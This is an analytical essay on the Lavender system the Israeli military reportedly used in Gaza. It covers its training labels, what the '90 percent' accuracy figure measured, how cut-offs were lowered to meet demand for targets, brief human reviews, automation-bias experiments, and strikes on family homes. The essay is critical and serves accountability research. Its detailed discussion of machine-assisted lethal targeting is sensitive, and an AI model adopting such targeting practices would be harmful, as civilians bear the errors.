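Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock wrote a paper on Lavender, *Automating civilian harm*, for the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Rehak presented their work in May 2026 to the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a German data-protection association, which summarised his talk in its *Bericht* (2026). He said that the data on Gaza's residents covers their communications, social media, payments, movements and family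 ties. He also placed Lavender in a longer history that includes the "signature strikes" of the war on terror, in which US forces attacked people because their behaviour matched a pattern.

It is uncertain what type of program Lavender is. The best clue is a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that Israel had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, but can't be sure. The 2021 date fits poorly with Abraham's description of Lavender as a program developed for the present war.

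The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning. This method suits cases in which a developer has known examples of one class, here suspected militants, and a much larger number of people about whom nobody has confirmed anything. For any pattern of behaviour, the program can learn what share of the people who show it are already in the files. The army wants to know what share are fighters. If the files contain no mistakes, the two are related as follows:

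share who are fighters = share already in the files ÷ share of such fighters whom the files cover

Suppose that 4% of the men who show some pattern are in the army's files of known fighters. If the files cover one in ten of the fighters who behave this way, 40% of the men are fighters. If the files cover half of those fighters, only 8% of the men are. These numbers are hypothetical, but the army faces the same uncertainty because it can't count the fighters it doesn't know about.

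Developers often deal with this by assuming that the known cases are a fair sample of all cases. B.'s testimony suggests that this assumption would have failed in Gaza, where Israel knew the senior men much better than the junior ones. Commanders and foot soldiers probably differ in whom they call and how often they move. A program trained mainly on commanders would be best at finding people who resembled them, although the army wanted it to find foot soldiers. For the same reason, a score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of membership. The program could rank people in a sensible order even if its scores were badly wrong as probabilities.

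### Who counted as an operative

One of Abraham's sources had worked with the military data-science team that trained Lavender. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Ministry of Internal Security, whom he did not consider militants. It bothered him that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who do rescue work.

The effect goes beyond those employees, because a program trained on rescue workers' phone records as examples of militants also raises the score of anyone with similar calls. The source regarded this as the serious consequence, because it made Lavender more likely to select civilians when the army applied it to the whole population. JINSA had found that the Gospel lacked examples of things that were not targets, whereas Lavender's reported fault was in its examples of targets. Adding more data labeled with the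 same loose definition would only reinforce that fault.

Another source doubted that "Hamas operative" could be defined precisely. He asked whether the term covers someone who helps Hamas in various ways but isn't paid by it, and whether it still covers a former member. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so many residents had some dealings with it through work or family. Whoever chose the training records had to answer these questions in practice, and their answers helped determine which people the army would consider killing.

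Human Rights Watch also warns that Lavender's output would be biased if its developers defined terrorism as broadly as the Israeli military does in the West Bank. There, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to banned groups or identifying with them. No public evidence shows which written definition, if any, the developers followed.

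A source told Abraham that fighters are usually over 17 but that this was not a condition, and Lavender marked some minors as suspected fighters.

### Phones and contacts as proxies

Under the law of war, a person's status depends on what he does and what part he plays in an armed group. Surveillance seldom records either directly, so the program uses records of whom he calls, which groups he joins and where his phone goes as proxies.

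Sariel's book gives some idea of which signs Lavender might use. It describes a very similar "target machine" that would raise suspicion of a person for their social connections, for being in a chat group with a suspected militant, or for repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Human Rights Watch cites these passages but says that nobody can fully know which data points Lavender uses without access to it.

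All of these signs have innocent explanations. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because they communicated in ways similar to militants. The program may have measured their communications correctly, but communicating in this way did not show that a person fought. Lavender also marked people based on somebody else's data, because they had the same name and nickname as an operative or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

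War can also change how well a sign identifies fighters. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30,000 of 500,000 men, or 6%, are fighters, and that before the war 60% of the fighters changed address often but only 5% of the other men did. A man who moved often would then have a 43% chance of being a fighter. If bombing and evacuation orders raised those shares to 80% and 70%, his chance would fall to 7%, barely above the 6% for a man chosen at random. If Lavender used changes of address, its developers would have had to retrain it or drop that feature within days, at about the time the army was deciding to rely on it.

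B said the most common mistake occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The army would then bomb that person at home with his family. Another source said people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, so no automatic method of matching a number to its user was fully reliable. This error can occur even when the score is right about the phone's first owner.

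Human analysts rely on proxies too, and B. thought Lavender had an advantage over them. He said that everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. His concern is reasonable, since grief and anger can distort an officer's judgment of who is dangerous. But showing that the program was safer would require the error rate of officers doing the same work by hand, which none of the sources gave. The program's lack of emotion also could not correct any faults in the definition of an operative, which people had supplied.

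### What "90 percent" measured

For roughly the first two weeks of the war, officers used Lavender's lists only as an aid. Abraham reports that intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found that it had been right about 90% of them. The army authorised general use on that basis. It then told officers to treat Lavender's selections like orders, with no need to ask why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

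Staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90% is the share of listed people who belonged on the list, which statisticians call precision. If one in ten of the 37,000 people listed at the peak did not belong on the list, Lavender had wrongly listed 3,700. Chance variation in the sample would change this only moderately. With a sample of 400, for example, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people.

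The word "accuracy" can also refer to other quantities, and the difference matters a lot when the people sought are rare. In the invented population of 500,000 men, 30,000 of whom are fighters, suppose a program flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of the other men. It flags 27,000 fighters and 23,500 others. The following figures all describe this program.

| What "accuracy" could mean | Calculation | Result |
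|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters whom the program flags | 27,000 of 30,000 | 90% |
| Share of other men whom it correctly leaves alone | 446,500 of 470,000 | 95% |
| Share of all men whom it classifies correctly | 473,500 of 500,000 | about 95% |
| Share of flagged men who are fighters | 27,000 of 50,500 | about 53% |

A spokesman could truthfully call this program 90% or 95% accurate, although nearly half the men on its list would be civilians. As in the example of the hidden weapons, this happens because the other men far outnumber the fighters, here by almost 16 to 1. For nine in ten flagged men to be fighters, a program that still caught 27,000 fighters could flag no more than 3,000 other men, or fewer than 7 in every 1,000 of them.

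As Abraham describes it, Lavender's 90% is the kind of figure in the last row, so the 23,500 mistakes in the example are not an estimate of how many Lavender made. The table matters because people have repeated the figure without its definition. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), for instance, lists "a 10% identification error margin" as one of three factors that expand coercive power in Gaza. That phrase could equally describe the first row or the last.

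Even as a measure of precision, the 90% depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham first reports it as accuracy in identifying people who belonged to Hamas, and later says that 10% of the human targets were not in its armed wing. An employee of a Hamas-run ministry might count as correct under the first description but not the second. If the checkers counted 90 out of 100 people as correctly identified, and 15 of those 90 worked in civilian jobs, only 75 would be fighters.

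The checkers also had to judge each case from intelligence files that probably came from the same surveillance that supplied Lavender. If the checkers shared the developers' loose idea of an operative, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct result. The check would then show only that the program agreed with the analysts, not that both were right. The army could not use later strikes to correct the figure either. Sources said it dropped its usual assessment after strikes on junior suspects, so it often didn't learn whether the target himself had died, let alone who he was.

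The IDF has not published the check, but the sources' account of how commanders treated the result suggests that the commanders knew about the errors in advance. One source said that there was no policy of zero errors and that staff treated mistakes statistically. Another defended this approach. He thought an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in war one had to accept some mistaken attacks.

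According to Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, Rehak argued in his talk that misclassification is part of how the system works and cannot be blamed on individual wrong decisions. Every method of targeting makes mistakes, but under the old one an officer investigated each person and could discover that a particular man had been wrongly identified. After the sample check, the army relied on an average. With an error rate of 10%, a reviewer can expect about ten of a hundred names to be wrong, but he cannot use the rate to work out which ones.

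### A cut-off that moved with demand

B. said that superiors constantly shouted at his team to bring them more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly enough to justify an attack, the team lowered the threshold for attacking. Rehak gave a similar account in his talk. He said that on some days the system at first found no enemies, so staff lowered the threshold to let the planned attacks continue. He may be relying on the same testimony, so his account should not count as separate confirmation.

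Lowering the cut-off adds people whom the program rated less likely to be fighters. Suppose that in the invented population a strict cut-off flags 18,000 fighters and 2,000 other men, so that 90% of the list is correct. A looser cut-off produces the list in the table, with 27,000 fighters and 23,500 others. Of the 30,500 men added, only 9,000, or about 30%, are fighters. A check carried out at the strict cut-off would find that 90% of the list was correct, but it would not measure the accuracy of the names added afterwards.

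This makes the estimate of 3,700 less certain. The list peaked at 37,000 people, and B. said the total changed all the time depending on the threshold officers set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Nobody has said which threshold applied when staff drew their sample. If it was stricter than the one that later produced the list of 37,000, more than 3,700 people were probably listed wrongly.

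B. seems to have meant that officers could either accept lower scores without changing the program or broaden the definition of an operative, which might mean changing the training data or the categories of people included. He said that under the broader definitions the machine began to include civil defence workers and police officers. He thought they helped Hamas govern but did not endanger soldiers, and that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them. His remarks show that at least one senior officer could see that the list included different kinds of people as well as more of them, but not how many of these people the army went on to attack.

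Rehak (2026) goes much further in *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, concluding that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. The evidence on scoring doesn't establish this. It fits better with commanders who wanted many targets and tolerated errors they knew about, since staff tested a sample before general use and B. regarded an attack on a police officer as a waste. Tolerating thousands of errors is also a grave charge, but an inquiry into it would look for different evidence.

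### The database reply

The IDF rejects this account. It says Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that no AI system identifies or predicts militants. Its spokesperson told Abraham that the systems are auxiliary tools that help officers incriminate targets, and that an analyst must independently verify that each attack would be lawful.

Elliott (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*. They would be easiest to reconcile if the IDF were using its words narrowly. A membership score estimates something about the present, so a spokesman might say that it doesn't "predict" anything. If a person formally approves every name, the spokesman might also say that the program doesn't "identify" anyone. The denial could then be literally true, but it would not refute the officers' main claims.

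The denial, read in its ordinary sense, is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 presentation, in which an officer of Unit 8200 described a tool that rated people on their likely association with a militant group. If that tool was Lavender, Lavender was more than a database. If it was another program, the IDF had software of the kind it says it does not use, though it may have stopped using it by the time of the war. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a score existed, but the evidence on how far the army relied on that score alone comes mostly from the six officers.

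The IDF's records could settle most of the dispute, especially the history of individual names. A database that cross-references intelligence can only return people whom someone has already entered information about, but B. said that Israel did not know who the junior operatives were. An inquiry could take 500 names at random from the 37,000 and check whether an analyst had recorded each person as a member before the program first scored them. If analysts had done so for nearly all of them, the IDF's description would be broadly right, but if they had done so for only a few, the program had identified the rest.

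A log of the cut-off would also help. If the officers are right, it should show changes on days when targets ran short, whereas a simple database would have no cut-off to record. The report on the sample check, if it survives, would show what the checkers accepted as proof of membership. Records of rejected nominations would help test the claim that analysts examined each person independently, because analysts who did so should have rejected many names from a list with thousands of errors.

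### Changing the score, then the cut-off

The what-if test gives different results on the two accounts. A hypothetical civil defence driver belongs to no armed group but talks every day to ministry officials, and his score is 70, above the cut-off. If his score were 30 and the rest of his file were unchanged, then on the officers' account he would never appear on the list and nobody would bomb his house, so the strike depends on the score. On the IDF's account the change would make no difference, because an analyst needs separate evidence to nominate anyone.

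If the driver made the same calls but fired rockets instead of driving an ambulance, his score would still be 70, because the program uses only his data. The score would not respond to the fact that matters most about him. The program may do much better across the whole population. If 90% of the people listed really were fighters, the scores responded to membership far more closely than random selection would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow probabilistic software to satisfy the tracking condition if it is reliable enough for its purpose. Here the purpose was to choose people to kill. A reviewing officer had to catch anything the score missed about this driver, and according to the sources, officers usually checked only that the target was male.

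The cut-off depended on the commanders' demand for more attacks. Suppose that on Monday it is 80 and the driver is not on the list. On Tuesday the team runs out of targets and lowers it to 65, which puts him on the list, although nothing about him has changed and nobody has learned anything new.

Lowering the cut-off treats a reason for wanting more targets as if it were evidence about who is a fighter. Commanders could reply that they are entitled to accept more risk when the military need is greater, and that the need was great in the weeks before infantry entered Gaza. That need may be a good reason to attack junior fighters whom the army would otherwise have left alone, but it doesn't help show that any particular man is a fighter.

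The test can also be run in reverse, by holding demand constant and adding a reason for caution. Something close to this happened during the war, when staff learned that the list contained police officers, rescue workers and men carrying other people's phones. If that discovery had affected the process, the army would have raised the cut-off, corrected the training data or required a fuller check. The sources describe no such correction in the early weeks. Later the army did stop producing junior targets in bulk for attacks on homes. The sources gave several reasons, none of which concerned whether the people on the list were fighters: American pressure, the destruction and displacement that had made it harder to link people to houses, and a wish to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

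## The officer's review of each target

An intelligence officer still had to approve each name on Lavender's list, so a wrong score or a loose cut-off could not kill anyone by itself. How much the officer's review protected people depended on what he looked at and what his orders let him do about what he found.

B., the senior officer in Abraham's investigation, gives the fullest description. He said he reviewed dozens of targets a day and spent 20 seconds on each, checking by voice that the target was a man. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. If the voice was male, B. had permission to bomb, subject to a separate check on expected civilian deaths. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

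According to the sources, the protocol required no other human check before the army bombed the home of a suspected junior militant, and officers did not have to read the raw intelligence. B. said they had checked more carefully at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time.

Before the war, the army used a more laborious procedure it called "incrimination". An officer had to confirm a man's rank and address and establish when he was at home. Sources who described earlier wars to the Guardian said that staff discussed each decision to add someone to the list of human targets, and that a legal adviser then signed off on it.

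The old procedure was slower, and it put the burden of proof on the officer, who had to show that a man was a commander before targeting him. Gaps in the evidence therefore protected the man. Under the wartime protocol, the officer started from the program's conclusion and looked for one specific reason to doubt it. If the officer knew nothing else about the man, the nomination went through.

This testimony covers only low-ranking suspects in the early weeks of the war. The dates are also hard to reconcile. The sources said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another source said that a few weeks later, when ground brigades entered Gaza, the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. The officers may have served in different units,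 but it is unclear from their accounts how long the practice of 20-second reviews continued and how many names it covered.

### What a short check can catch

The list held 37,000 names at its peak. Nobody has published how many of them officers reviewed, so the table shows only the scale of the task. It is based on a team of 50 officers working ten hours a day. The team size is invented, though the targets directorate alone had hundreds of staff.

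| Time spent on each name | One person's time for 37,000 names | Time for the team of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | About 4 hours |
| 5 minutes | About 3,080 hours | About 6 days |
| 20 minutes | About 12,300 hours | About 25 days |
| 60 working days, the low end of Mimran's estimate for producing a target by hand | 2.2 million working days | More than 120 years |

An Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", as The Conversation reported. The last row supports his claim if he meant the kind of research behind pre-war targets. But the army had options between 20 seconds and 60 days. For example, fifty officers could have spent 20 minutes on every name in less than a month.

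By B.'s own figures, checking 60 names a day at 20 seconds each would have taken 20 minutes of his shift. At five minutes each, it would have taken five hours. He presumably had other duties, and the army wanted targets at once, but the number of names does not explain why he spent 20 seconds on each.

The time matters less than what the officer could discover in it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong, in line with the army's reported sample, and that 2 of those 10 people are women. That share is invented. The officer rejects the two women and passes everyone else:

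share still wrong = wrong names kept ÷ all names kept = 8 ÷ 98 ≈ 8.2%

The error rate falls from 10% to about 8%. If none of the wrong names belonged to women, it would stay at 10%, and if half of them did, it would fall to 5.3%. B.'s account suggests that few of the wrong names were women's, since he blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on phones that had passed to other men. A voice check would miss all of those mistakes, but it would catch a phone that had gone to a wife, which another source said also happened.

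A longer review would have taken more of the officers' time and lost the commander some real targets, at least for now. Whoever set the protocol was in effect deciding whether that was too much. In an invented example, an officer spends 20 minutes per name comparing recent calls with older ones and looking for any sign of military activity. He catches 8 of the 10 wrong names but also rejects 9 of the 90 real fighters, because their files contain little evidence. Of the 83 names left, 2 are wrong, or 2.4%. Across 37,000 names, this review would remove 2,960 people who did not belong on the list and take a little over four hours of an officer's time for each of them.

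### The rule of independent examination

In its full reply to the Guardian, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said that under its directives analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives. It added that the Lavender database was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

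Taken at face value, that last remark means somebody had to do more work before a name became a target. The officers agree that there was a further step, but the dispute is over what it involved. Elliott usefully distinguishes gathering data from analysing it and asks what happened after the machine's initial processing. The IDF did not say how long an examination took, which records an analyst had to open or how often analysts rejected a name.

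An examination could be called "independent" simply because a human looked at the program's nomination, and B.'s check meets that standard. In a more useful sense, an examination is independent if it draws on evidence that could show the program to be wrong about whether the man belongs to an armed group. A voice on the line is independent evidence of the speaker's sex, but it is almost no evidence of membership. The IDF's statement could therefore be true in the weaker sense while the officers' account was also accurate.

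Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also challenge the officers' account. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, they write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and place the controversy outside the scope of their paper. The footnote gives no other figure for the length of a review, so it is weak grounds for setting aside an officer's description of his own work. Its claim about confidence levels agrees with the officers, who also said that their superiors decided what level was enough.

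### Experiments on machine advice

Many commentators explain the brief review by automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence that it is sound. Approving most of Lavender's names would not in itself show automation bias. If a list is right nine times in ten and an officer has no other evidence, he doesn't overrate it by believing the next man is probably a fighter. He would show the bias if he ignored contrary evidence, or didn't look for any because he treated the program's answer as final.

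*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest in subject to Gaza. The researchers asked people to play drone operators and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall what the mark had been. A robot then gave its own answer, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

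The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Its opinions were random, and nobody learned during the task whether an answer had been right.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
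| Correct answers after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. That makes the result more relevant to software like Lavender, which has no face or voice. Participants were also less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians, so they did not treat the two possible mistakes as equal.

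In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they next received a suggestion, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

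People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. How readily they followed the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background had a 20% chance of switching, those with somewhat more had a peak of 25%, and those with the most had 16%. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But switching is only an indirect measure of bias, because a person who drops a wrong answer for a correct suggestion has used the algorithm well.

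The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues gives a reason to think that the public would perform this task differently from the military staff who do it in practice. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no such reason. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's suggestion against the visible features of the aircraft.

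The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones in which the algorithm was right. For the rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time.

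The cadets' training may not explain their results. The civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets also volunteered, for a small amount of course credit. Still, the study shows that future officers can resist bad machine advice when they can check it.

That condition probably explains much of the gap between these results and Holbrook's. A participant who had forgotten a mark shown for two-thirds of a second had nothing to check the robot's opinion against, whereas the cadets could still look at the aircraft's wing. Participants who changed their answer to match the robot's had been only about 50% confident in it at first, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs. In Gaza, the officer's position depended on the protocol. He would have resembled a cadet with the aircraft in view if he had the raw intelligence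 open, but when he had only a voice to go on, he was closer to Holbrook's participants, at least in judging whether the man was a fighter.

All these experiments also differed from the officer's review in that people gave their own answer before they heard from the machine. A reviewing officer saw the nomination first and may never have formed a view of his own. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, a method that reduced overtrust in an earlier study about planning healthy meals. For Lavender, this would have meant giving an officer a file without the score and asking for his own assessment of the man.

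High accuracy can make people less careful, too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the account of B., who said that officers cut back their checks after finding that Lavender was usually right. When a tool is wrong one time in ten, a bored reviewer sees few errors that would keep them alert, but thousands of the wrong people still end up on the list.

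People may trust a machine on facts while distrusting it on morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. People seldom describe themselves as blind followers, so this is weak evidence of how they would act. But it suggests one reason officers might put up little resistance to a score. Lavender's output looked like a finding of fact about a man, and the moral decision to treat every such man as a target was already policy.

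The participants in these studies were not under orders to accept the machine's answer, no superior was waiting for more targets, and no one would die. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that later studies should recruit people with relevant expertise. Real deaths might make officers more careful than volunteers, while exhaustion and grief after 7 October might make them less so. The experiments show that people commonly defer to a machine when they are unsure and can't check its answer, but not what share of the approvals in Gaza came from such deference.

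### Three roles for the human

In *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target* (2024), Kozlovski, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, asked what purpose a person in the targeting chain should serve. He used the standard of Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who hold that meaningful control requires a human to fill three roles: a fail-safe who can stop a mistaken attack, someone who can be held accountable for it, and a moral agent who makes the decision as a moral one.

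In principle, people can still fill all three roles when software only recommends targets. Analysts can reject a bad recommendation, an approval leaves a clear line of responsibility, and several people have a chance to use their conscience. Kozlovski argues that in the reported use of Lavender, people filled these roles in name only. He does not claim to have confirmed Abraham's account, but says that even if it is wrong, it illustrates how an army might soon use such systems.

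The role of fail-safe is the easiest to test against the testimony. A fail-safe needs information that could reveal a mistake, enough time to use it, and the authority to stop the attack. The officer had all three when the program listed a woman, but when it listed a man by mistake, he lacked the information and the time. He may also have lacked the authority, since he had been told to treat the program's choice as an order. The later check on civilian deaths could still stop the strike because of who else was in the house, but it would not have revealed that the target was the wrong man.

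Kozlovski blames part of this on opacity. A program that weighs many features may give results that even its designers can't explain, and he argues that an officer who has no explanation for a recommendation can hardly dispute it. This seems overstated. An officer can discover that a man drives an ambulance without knowing why Lavender scored him at 80. Pre-war analysts built their cases from intercepts and addresses, without any score to explain. Opacity makes the program harder to correct, but B. left the man unchecked because the protocol didn't require a check.

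Whether the review provided accountability is less clear. An officer who approves a name leaves a record of his decision, so formally someone was accountable. Kozlovski considers the argument that if analysts were only following a protocol, the blame should move up to the officers who wrote it. He finds this plausible but, citing the scholar Elke Schwarz, worries that automation bias erodes the sense of responsibility. How to divide the blame is a separate question, but a person who had 20 seconds and no file is a poor candidate for most of it.

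B. said of Lavender that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made it easier. The procedure seems to have relieved him of a moral decision. But the officers still made moral judgments. One was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier of so little importance, and he called such men "garbage targets". He objected to the policy, but he only had to check whether the target was male, and that step gave him no way to act on his objection. Officers could therefore have moral reasons that did not affect which strikes went ahead.

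Theories of control also disagree about the third role. If a future Lavender never made a mistake, a process built on it might, on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, track the relevant reasons very well with no thought from the reviewing officer, provided that other people and rules took care of the rest. Kozlovski thinks a problem would remain, because "Hamas operative" has no exact boundary, so the program partly creates the category it is meant to detect, and because treating people as statistics degrades them even when the statistics are good. The first point also applies to human analysts, who must decide who counts as an operative. But an analyst can be asked to defend where he drew the line in a particular case, and under the reported protocol nobody had drawn it for the man being targeted.

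Kozlovski concludes that rubber-stamping and opacity made human involvement "virtually irrelevant". The testimony supports him when the target was a man. So does the what-if test, since the officer would have approved the target whether the man fired rockets or drove an ambulance.

### Bias in the officer or permission from above

Officers with a duty to examine each man might have spent only 20 seconds on a review because they had come to trust the program too much. Or their superiors might have decided that a short check was enough, in which case the officers were following instructions. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, writing that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions and not with a biased operator.

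The reason for the short checks affects how the IDF's defence should be judged. If officers gradually became careless, the directive requiring independent examination was genuine and individuals failed to follow it. If commanders authorised the short check, the directive no longer reflected what the army wanted its staff to do for junior targets.

Most of the testimony favours permission. The sources described a decision made at a particular time, after staff had checked a sample, and a protocol that followed from it. They also knew about the errors, whereas a biased officer typically thinks the machine is better than it is. One source said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about a man, because "statistically it's fine". An officer quoted by the Israeli news site Ynet described the same pressure for targets that B. did, though his remarks come from the same wave of reporting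 and may not be independent. Experts whom +972 Magazine interviewed after the investigation also pointed to command decisions. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the magazine that the technology was a problem but that people had decided how to use it.

The experiments give this some support. Even Holbrook's participants, who had almost no other information, kept their first opinion about a third of the time or more when the robot disagreed, and the cadets rejected plenty of good advice. If officers approved practically every man on the list, that would be hard to explain as ordinary overtrust. The comparison is rough, because officers who never formed a first opinion had none to keep.

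Automation bias may still have played a part. B. said that "at some point" they came to rely on the automatic system, which sounds more like a habit than an order. He also said the program had proven itself, although the army often didn't check whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects. The commanders could have been biased as well. A commander who saw "90 percent" and approved general use without asking what the checkers counted as correct would have made the same mistake as an over-trusting operator, with far greater effect. Automation bias can therefore lead commanders to let officers skip a check, and officers who are allowed to skip it soon stop wanting to do it.

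The army's records could distinguish between these explanations much better than interviews can. The written orders for reviewing junior targets would show whether and when commanders set the short check. Software that displays files usually logs who opened each one and for how long. If review times dropped in every unit on the day of the authorisation, an order is the likely cause. A gradual decline that was faster in some officers than in others, with no change in the rules, would suggest bias. Rejection rates would help show what the reviews achieved. In the invented examples above, the voice check rejects 2 names in 100 and the longer review rejects 17.

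The army could also have tested its reviewers during the war. It could have added the files of known civilians to the queue and counted how many the officers approved, or given two groups of officers the same files and instructions but shown the score to only one group. If the group that saw the score approved many more of the civilians, the score was influencing its decisions. If both groups approved nearly everyone, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

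The most telling comparison is between reviews of senior commanders and reviews of foot soldiers, and it needs no experiment because the same army was conducting both at the same time. If the logs showed that officers spent an hour on a battalion commander and 20 seconds on a foot soldier during the same shift, a general tendency to trust machine advice too much would explain very little of the difference.

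## Strikes on family homes and the estimate of who was inside

After an officer approved a name, the army had to find the man, and it usually waited for low-ranking suspects to come home. Abraham reports that "Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs built for this. These programs tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his house, which the officer then marked for bombing. One source called the method "broad hunting", in which officers pasted in hundreds of names and waited to see whom they could kill.

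Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but it did not explain how it did so and could not establish any other technical details. The tool reportedly works by tracking mobile phones. Human Rights Watch warns that neither cell-tower signals nor GPS data is accurate enough on its own to locate a phone for a precise attack.

In the first two weeks, before the army extended the tracking to everyone Lavender had marked, officers entered several thousand names. These included members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to add. One recalled adding about 1,200 people in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. It made sense to him at the time, but he later thought it a serious decision to make alone.

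### Why the army waited until they were home

The officers said the army bombed men at home because they were easier to find there than at a firing position. Its surveillance systems could automatically link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. A., who served in a target operations room, said the army bombed homes "without hesitation, as a first option".

Abraham's sources partly agreed with the IDF that Hamas fights from among civilians, and described tunnels under hospitals and schools. But they said these strikes hit houses where no military activity was taking place.

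*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, traced the new policy on rank-and-file fighters to an order the military leadership issued on 7 October. A. illustrated the result with the example of a house containing one operative and ten civilians. The ten would usually be women and children, so most of the dead would be too. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. The figures don't show how many of those families lived with a man on Lavender's list.

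An Israeli commander could argue that a fighter who spends his days in a tunnel can be reached only when he goes home. This is a serious argument for attacking a battalion commander at home, but a weaker one for attacking foot soldiers, since E. said the army later stopped attacking them altogether, mainly to save bombs.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The officers said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems, but they did not know how many people the strikes had killed. The IDF could have had no policy of killing that many people and still have preferred to attack suspects at home, as the officers said.

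### The bomb and the building

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects. C. said that precise bombs were expensive and scarce, and that nobody wanted to waste them on unimportant people. A junior suspect in a high-rise was therefore fairly safe, because killing him would have required a costlier "floor bomb" that limits the damage to part of a building. If he lived in a house with only a few floors, the army could destroy the whole building with everyone inside.

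By this account, the army would no longer bomb the same man and his family if they moved from a two-storey house to the tenth floor of a tower, even though his military importance and the number of his relatives had not changed. Price may not have been the only reason, because an unguided bomb on a tower could also have killed far more people than the officers were allowed to kill.

Two officers told Kingsley that by November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones, but an earlier RUSI commentary stated that Israel had access to "massive quantities" of precision munitions. Both could be accurate, since Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks. But if E. is right that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, the shortage came after the army had decided not to use guided bombs on these men.

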